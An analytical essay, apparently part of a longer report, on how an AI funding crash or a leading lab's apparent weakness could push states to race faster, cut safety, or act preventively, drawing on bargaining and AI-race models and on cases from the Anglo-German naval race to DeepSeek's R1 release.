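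If investors had lost confidence because AI had stopped improving, warnings about more powerful systems would be easy to dismiss. The warnings would be as relevant as before if developers had borrowed too much while their models kept improving. Campaigners would still have to convince people who had just lost money on AI, and they would have a better chance if they had drafted their laws and found cautious donors before the crash.

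## How perceived weakness leads states to speed up or act against a rival

News that a leading lab is short of money may lead a foreign government to change its plans, even though the shortage doesn't reduce anyone else's resources the way a chip restriction reduces a rival's computing power. Governments base their choices partly on who they expect to be ahead in a few years, and a failed funding round or a fall in share prices can change that expectation overnight.

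Suppose Chinese officials thought their country had a 30 percent chance of overtaking the United States in AI, and an American crash led them to raise that estimate to 60 percent. They might spend more because success looked more likely. American officials who foresaw that reaction might also spend more, or try to hold China back. Both governments would have changed course before either country's supply of chips changed.

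### When a declining state gains by acting first

A state takes preventive action when it moves against a rival now because it fears how strong the rival will be later. This is puzzling, because conflict destroys things both sides value, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that two states can fail to reach such a settlement even if they fully agree about each other's strength and aims, because the rising state cannot bind itself to keep the bargain once it is stronger.

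*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a simple model. A leader and a follower divide benefits worth 1 a year. If they fight, the winner takes all the benefits for good, but the conflict destroys a share d of them. The follower would win with probability p this year and p + Δ from next year on. Both states value a benefit due in a year at δ times one due today.

From next year, the follower can demand (p + Δ)(1 − d) a year, because fighting would bring it that much on average. It would gladly promise to ask for less if that bought peace today, but no court could hold it to the promise. The most the leader can get from peace is therefore everything this year and whatever the follower leaves it afterwards. The leader does better by fighting at once if

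δ(p + Δ) − p > d/(1 − d)

For very patient states, with δ close to 1, this becomes Δ(1 − d) > d. Fearon's own condition is δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the follower's chances now and later, and C is the leader's fixed cost of fighting.

For example, suppose the benefits are worth 100 a year and δ is 0.95, so that all present and future benefits are worth 2,000 today. Conflict would destroy 20 percent of them, and the follower's chance of winning is about to rise from 30 to 60 percent. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2,000, or 1,120, to the leader. Peace is worth at most 1,088 to the leader, the present value of 100 this year and 52 a year after that. The leader therefore attacks, although the conflict destroys 400 that the two states could have shared.

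The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the follower's chance rose by 10 points a year for three years, the leader could collect the full 100 in each of those years. Peace would then be worth up to 1,177 to the leader, so it would not attack.

The leader in this example does not expect the follower to attack it later. As Fearon stresses, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In AI, such a peace might mean depending on foreign models or following another country's technical standards.

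#### A temporary crisis and a lasting decline

The leader in the example acts because it foresees a lasting decline. A temporary funding crisis reverses the roles. Suppose an unexpected crisis has already raised the follower's chance to 60 percent, but it will fall back to 30 percent when the leader recovers next year. The follower then has a reason to act before its position gets worse.

Fighting during the crisis is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 2,000, or 960, to the follower. The leader could offer it the whole 100 this year, but after recovering would insist on at least 56 a year, leaving the follower at most 44. The follower's best peaceful total is therefore 936, so it fights while the leader is weak. A leader that reassures everyone that its trouble will soon pass could make fighting more likely, because the follower learns that it has little time to act.

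If the leader's decline is lasting and already complete, neither state has a reason to hurry. Conflict would be worth 640 to the leader and 960 to the follower, so they would have 400 more to share if they avoided it. The leader has to concede more than before, but the follower gains nothing by acting today instead of next year.

#### How large the shift must be

These examples depend on a very large change in power. If conflict destroys 20 percent of the benefits, the follower's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points, even when both states are very patient. OpenAI's missing $15 billion in autumn 2026 could hardly have shifted the balance between the United States and China that far. An expectation that one state was about to build a far more powerful system might be enough.

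If conflict destroys half the benefits or more, no shift in the odds is large enough to justify it, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points. This is a reason to doubt that nuclear-armed states would start a war over AI. If a less destructive step, such as a trade restriction, destroyed only 5 percent of the benefits, a shift of about 5 points would be enough. However, the model assumes that acting settles the contest for good, and a trade restriction rarely does.

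Analysts disagree about whether AI could shift power fast enough to make states speed up or act against a rival. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's argument and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* treats the risk as dependent on several variables. Contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) debate whether the greater danger is the uncertain period before AGI or the race itself.

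#### The cost of staying ready

Powell describes a second reason to act, which doesn't require a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a successful attack would end that expense. If both states are very patient and attacking brings no military advantage, at least one of them prefers conflict when fighting would destroy a smaller share of their joint resources than they spend on deterring each other.

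In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He did not choose war, and the United States paid for deterrence for another four decades.

Expensive capital could strengthen a state's motive to act against a rival by making it harder to keep up in AI. But the spending is still small next to the cost of a war. The $720 billion to $740 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026 is a little over 2 percent of US GDP, and much of it earns revenue. A state that could no longer afford the race would probably drop out or look for a cheaper source of strength rather than go to war.

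Powell shows that leaders may choose a conflict that harms their country if winning would help them stay in office. If a crash made a government unpopular, its leaders could find a confrontation abroad more attractive.

### When states disagree about who is weak

If two states disagree about their odds of winning, conflict can start even when neither expects the balance of power to change. Suppose the leader thinks its funding crisis is trivial and gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning, while the follower thinks the crisis is serious and gives itself 60 percent. If the benefits total 100 a year and 20 percent of them are at risk, the leader will accept no less than 56 a year and the follower no less than 48. These minimums add up to 104, so no division satisfies both states.

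Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50 percent. Japan had better information about both armies but could not prove it without giving away its plans.

A leader in financial trouble similarly struggles to convince rivals that it is still strong, because it would deny being weak whether or not it was. Audited accounts help, although they reveal little about a state's secret research. The leader may therefore try to show its strength by doing something a weak leader would find hard to do, such as making a huge public investment or releasing its best system early. Fearon notes that a state in apparent decline may even fight to show that it is stronger than others believe.

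#### Deals that keep the follower's threat alive

The leader could try to pay a follower to stay out of the race, but then the leader has the commitment problem. Once it is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep paying, and the follower knows this from the start. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, found that sharing technology can work when payments would not. The leader shares some discoveries, and in return the follower gives up one dangerous line of research. Because the follower keeps learning, it could still rejoin the race if the leader stopped sharing.

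Their model for this is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build such weapons but only nine have, though alliances also explain some of this restraint.

When the rewards for winning are high, this kind of deal requires a gap between the rivals that is neither too large nor too small. A shock that weakened a leader that was far ahead could therefore make a deal possible, while one that brought the rivals almost level could end it.

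### What a leader's weakness does in a technology race

Most responses to a rival's weakness are much milder than an attack. A state can develop faster or deploy a system before it understands the dangers. Three models cover these choices, but none includes investors, so a funding crisis has to be represented as a change in capability, the speed of learning or the odds.

#### Deploying now or waiting

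*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology at an unpredictable pace. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version if it has one, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without danger. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing to the rival lowers a state's payoff by e, a measure of enmity between 0 and 1.

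When enmity is moderate, or its technology is unlikely to work, a state one level behind its rival waits to deploy unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the technology has a decent chance of working, the follower deploys early despite the danger, because it may not get a better chance to win. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

A shock that brought the leader down to the follower's level could therefore raise or lower the risk. The risk rises between moderate rivals because the follower now joins the race, but it falls between bitter rivals because the follower can compete with a safer version and no longer has to gamble. By contrast, a narrower lead was always more dangerous in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

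Both states learn equally fast in this model. If a funding crisis instead slowed only the leader, the leader would have more reason to deploy while still ahead, and the follower would have more reason to wait because it could hope to catch up and compete safely.

#### Private and public weakness

Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that the developer with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. State i's performance kᵢ is its capability minus the safety level it chooses, and it wins with probability

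e^(mkᵢ)/(e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

The decisiveness parameter, m, measures how much a small advantage matters. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins about 60 percent of the time if m is 2 and 77 percent if m is 6.

When each state knows only its own capability, weaker states choose less safety. A leader that privately learned it had lost capability would therefore become less careful, while a follower that didn't know about the loss would not change its behavior. If the loss became public, both states would cut safety to win if the gap between them was now small, but would compete less if it was still large.

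The earlier finding that public knowledge usually makes a race safer depends on how decisive a small advantage is. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, private knowledge is safer once decisiveness (m) exceeds about 6. Hiding a leader's trouble could therefore be sensible late in a race, when everyone knows what remains to be done and a small advantage is likely to win.

In the main model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's carelessness can also cause one, each state is less responsible for safety and chooses less of it. If the winner's and loser's carelessness matter equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose 55 percent as much safety as in the main model, provided they were not already choosing the maximum.

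#### When suspicion is enough

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less attention to safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with a probability x below one half.

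If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, both countries accelerate whatever each expects the other to do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, despite c.

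Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3, so that the gain is 16. If c is 20, both countries would rather hold back together. But suppose one of them thinks there is a chance q that the other will accelerate. Accelerating is then the better choice if 16 is greater than (1 − q) × 20, which holds when q exceeds 20 percent. A rumour that a leader in financial trouble is about to rush out a system could therefore make the follower accelerate, even if the rumour is false. The leader can reason the same way about the follower.

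Abraham and colleagues treat the countries as identical, so their model does not directly show what happens when a leader weakens. One can extend it by giving the leader a 90 percent chance of coming first. Accelerating can then raise that chance by at most 10 points, a gain of 8. Suppose the follower is so far behind that accelerating alone would also add only 10 points to its chance. With a c of 10, both countries could then hold back. Now suppose a shock cuts the leader's chance to 60 percent, and accelerating alone would add 20 points for either country. The gain would be 16 for each, and both would accelerate.

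Restraint is easier when rivals make repeated decisions, if careful development brings good returns along the way and AGI still looks distant. An investment shock could undermine both, for example if investors started rewarding only the fastest lab. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also considers dangers that build up over time, which could create conditions for cooperation too.

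### The Anglo-German naval race

Governments have reacted to apparent weakness in several past cases, though none involved a technology quite like AI. In 1898 and 1900, Germany passed laws to build a battle fleet strong enough to make Britain reluctant to fight it. Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral behind the plan, expected a "danger zone", a period in which Britain might destroy the fleet before it was ready. In 1904 Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested such an attack to King Edward VII. The British government never adopted the idea and outbuilt Germany instead.

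In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was secretly building faster than its published schedule and might soon match the Royal Navy's newest ships. They ordered eight large warships instead of four. Germany had not sped up as much as they feared, but Britain's naval budget rose from £32.3 million in 1908–09 to £40.6 million two years later.

How long each side could stay in the naval race depended on the taxes it could raise. In 1909 the British government proposed higher taxes on large incomes and new taxes on land to pay for warships and old-age pensions. The House of Lords rejected the budget, but it became law the following year after an election. Germany's central government relied mostly on duties and taxes on goods, because the German states kept most direct taxes for themselves. In June 1909 the German parliament rejected an inheritance tax, and Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow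 resigned. By 1913 Germany was spending about half as much on its navy as Britain and had made its army the priority again.

Historians disagree about what caused the Anglo-German naval race. Arthur Marder saw Britain's naval reforms as a response to Germany. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert gave more weight to the cost of the fleet and to threats from France and Russia, and Matthew Seligmann later defended the importance of the German threat. Eckart Kehr and Volker Berghahn argued that Germany built its fleet partly to unite conservative voters against the socialists. If they are right, German shipbuilding was not simply a response to British strength.

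Germany's financial weakness may have been more dangerous on land. Niall Ferguson argued in 1994 that Germany's difficulty in raising taxes led its generals to believe they were losing the arms race, which made them more willing to risk war in 1914. This is the kind of lasting decline that the preventive model describes. Fearon agrees that German leaders feared Russia's growing army, but notes that they seem to have hoped Russia would back down, so the fear probably did not cause the war by itself.

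### Sputnik and the missile gap

The United States was richer than the Soviet Union in October 1957, when the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority. After Sputnik, the government sped up the programme. One launch failed in December, and another succeeded at the end of January 1958. That year the government also created NASA and approved about $1 billion for education in science and languages. NASA's annual spending rose from $145 million in 1959 to $5.9 billion in 1966.

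At the same time, American officials believed they were behind in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, he hoped that an apparent lead would win concessions, but the United States responded by building more missiles. The US Air Force had estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds by 1959, but in 1961 they had four and the United States had 40. By 1965 the American total had passed 1,000.

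Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as an example of a gap that is publicly known to be narrow, and the missile race as an example of a state privately thinking it is far behind. The missile race fits their model only loosely. States in the model are uncertain about a rival but not systematically wrong, whereas American estimates of Soviet missiles were too high by a factor of dozens or more.

The false belief also does not explain the whole build-up, which continued after officials knew it was false. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. Desmond Ball attributed the final number of missiles largely to bargaining between the White House, the Air Force and Congress. Christopher Preble argued that John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap partly because he wanted higher government spending.

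Historians disagree about how much Sputnik changed US policy. Walter McDougall described it as the start of a lasting expansion of state-directed technology. Robert Divine stressed how much Eisenhower resisted pressure to spend more, including his refusal to adopt most of a $44 billion defence plan that advisers gave him in November 1957. Most of NASA's growth came after Kennedy decided in 1961 to send astronauts to the Moon. A scare may therefore create new agencies quickly, while the largest budgets depend on what later leaders want.

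### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge. The government spent about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) on it. The United States led in AI, but Japanese companies had been taking the market for memory chips, and some American researchers warned that they would take the computer market next.

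In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced the Strategic Computing programme, on which it planned to spend $600 million over five years. Its goals included a self-driving military vehicle and an assistant for pilots. The programme had cost about $1 billion by the time it ended in 1993. Britain started its own £350 million programme, named after John Alvey, the same year that DARPA announced Strategic Computing.

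The timing suggests that Japan caused the American programme, but other explanations also fit. In their history of Strategic Computing, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman trace the programme largely to ambitions that Robert Kahn, a senior DARPA official, already had for machine intelligence. On this view, Japan's project mainly helped sell the idea to Congress. Paul Edwards treats the programme as part of President Reagan's military build-up against the Soviet Union.

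Neither project produced the intelligent machines its planners had described, so the United States had reacted to a threat that never arrived. The money still paid for useful research, especially on parallel computing. Officials who want a larger budget have a reason to say their country is behind, so their warnings are weak evidence that it is.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost $5.6 million in computing, excluding earlier research and experiments. A week after the release, Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, or about $590 billion, which was then the largest one-day loss for any American company. Investors feared that labs would need fewer chips and that the American lead was smaller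 than they had thought.

American officials reacted within days. President Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry, but said cheaper AI could be a good thing. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said there was evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Members of Congress proposed banning DeepSeek's app from government devices, and others called for tighter chip controls. Amodei supported the controls, but argued that the model's low cost was roughly in line with the industry's normal rate of improvement. On his reading, the news revealed much less American weakness than the fall in share prices suggested.

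The large technology companies did not cut their investment. Microsoft kept its plan to spend about $80 billion in its financial year, and Meta kept its plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025. In early February, Alphabet said it would spend $75 billion that year, up from $52.5 billion in 2024, and Amazon said it would spend about $100 billion, up from $83 billion. By the summer, Nvidia's share price had passed its earlier level.

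This fits the prediction that a leader works harder when a rival comes closer, but only weakly supports it. Microsoft and Meta had announced their plans before the shares fell. The companies could also have expected cheaper AI to attract more users and so require more chips, as Satya Nadella argued at the time. Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. It released o3-mini on January 31, but had already planned to do so around then. There is no public evidence that any American lab reduced its safety testing because of DeepSeek.

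### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

DeepSeek's release prompted more investment talk than hostility, but a state that expected a rival to gain lasting dominance might act against it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could deter states from making an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, because each would expect its rivals to disable the project. The paper calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

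The preventive-action condition helps explain why such a threat might be credible. Dominance would shift power enormously, and sabotage would destroy far less than a war. But if sabotage does so little damage, a state could also gain by using it against a much smaller advance. Deterrence is stable only if a state would gain from sabotaging a bid for dominance but not from sabotaging ordinary progress.

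*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examines the comparison between preventive sabotage and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, but preventive sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so states would have to recognise a bid for dominance in time.

#### Detection

A government can count missile silos from space, but a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are serving customers or training a dangerous system. A threat to stop such training deters a rival only if the rival expects to be detected. If a state would gain 100 from training the system in secret but lose 50 if a rival detected and stopped it, the chance of detection must exceed two thirds to deter the attempt.

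#### Misjudgement

Observers may also mistake ordinary development for a bid for dominance. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is making such a bid. Observers recognise 90 percent of real bids, but also misread ordinary development as a bid 10 percent of the time. About two thirds of their alarms would then be false.

Investment shocks could make states more likely to misjudge their rivals. A record fundraising round or a government rescue of a failing lab might look from abroad like preparation for a final push to win the AI race. A crash might make a rival think it has only a few months to act before the leader recovers. States under this pressure would have little time to check whether their interpretation was right.

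#### Escalation

The state that suffers sabotage decides how serious it was, and might treat damage to its most valuable industry as an act of war, particularly if people died. Suppose sabotage would destroy 2 percent of the benefits if no war followed, but had a one-in-ten chance of starting a war that destroyed 60 percent. On average it would destroy 7.8 percent, almost four times the loss without a war. An attacker that underestimated the risk of war would therefore be too willing to act.

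Defenders of the proposal can reply that states might sabotage each other's AI projects anyway, so clear warnings would be safer than acting by surprise. This argument is reasonable if the states agree on what the warnings cover. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war as the basis for controlling AI and instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

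RAND's AGI Rideout strategy also relies on resilience. It would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and would prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, without restricting the pace of development. In the preventive model, these defences reduce Δ, because a rival's breakthrough would give it less power over others. A state that could withstand coming second would have less reason to act when a rival pulled ahead, or when its own funding failed.
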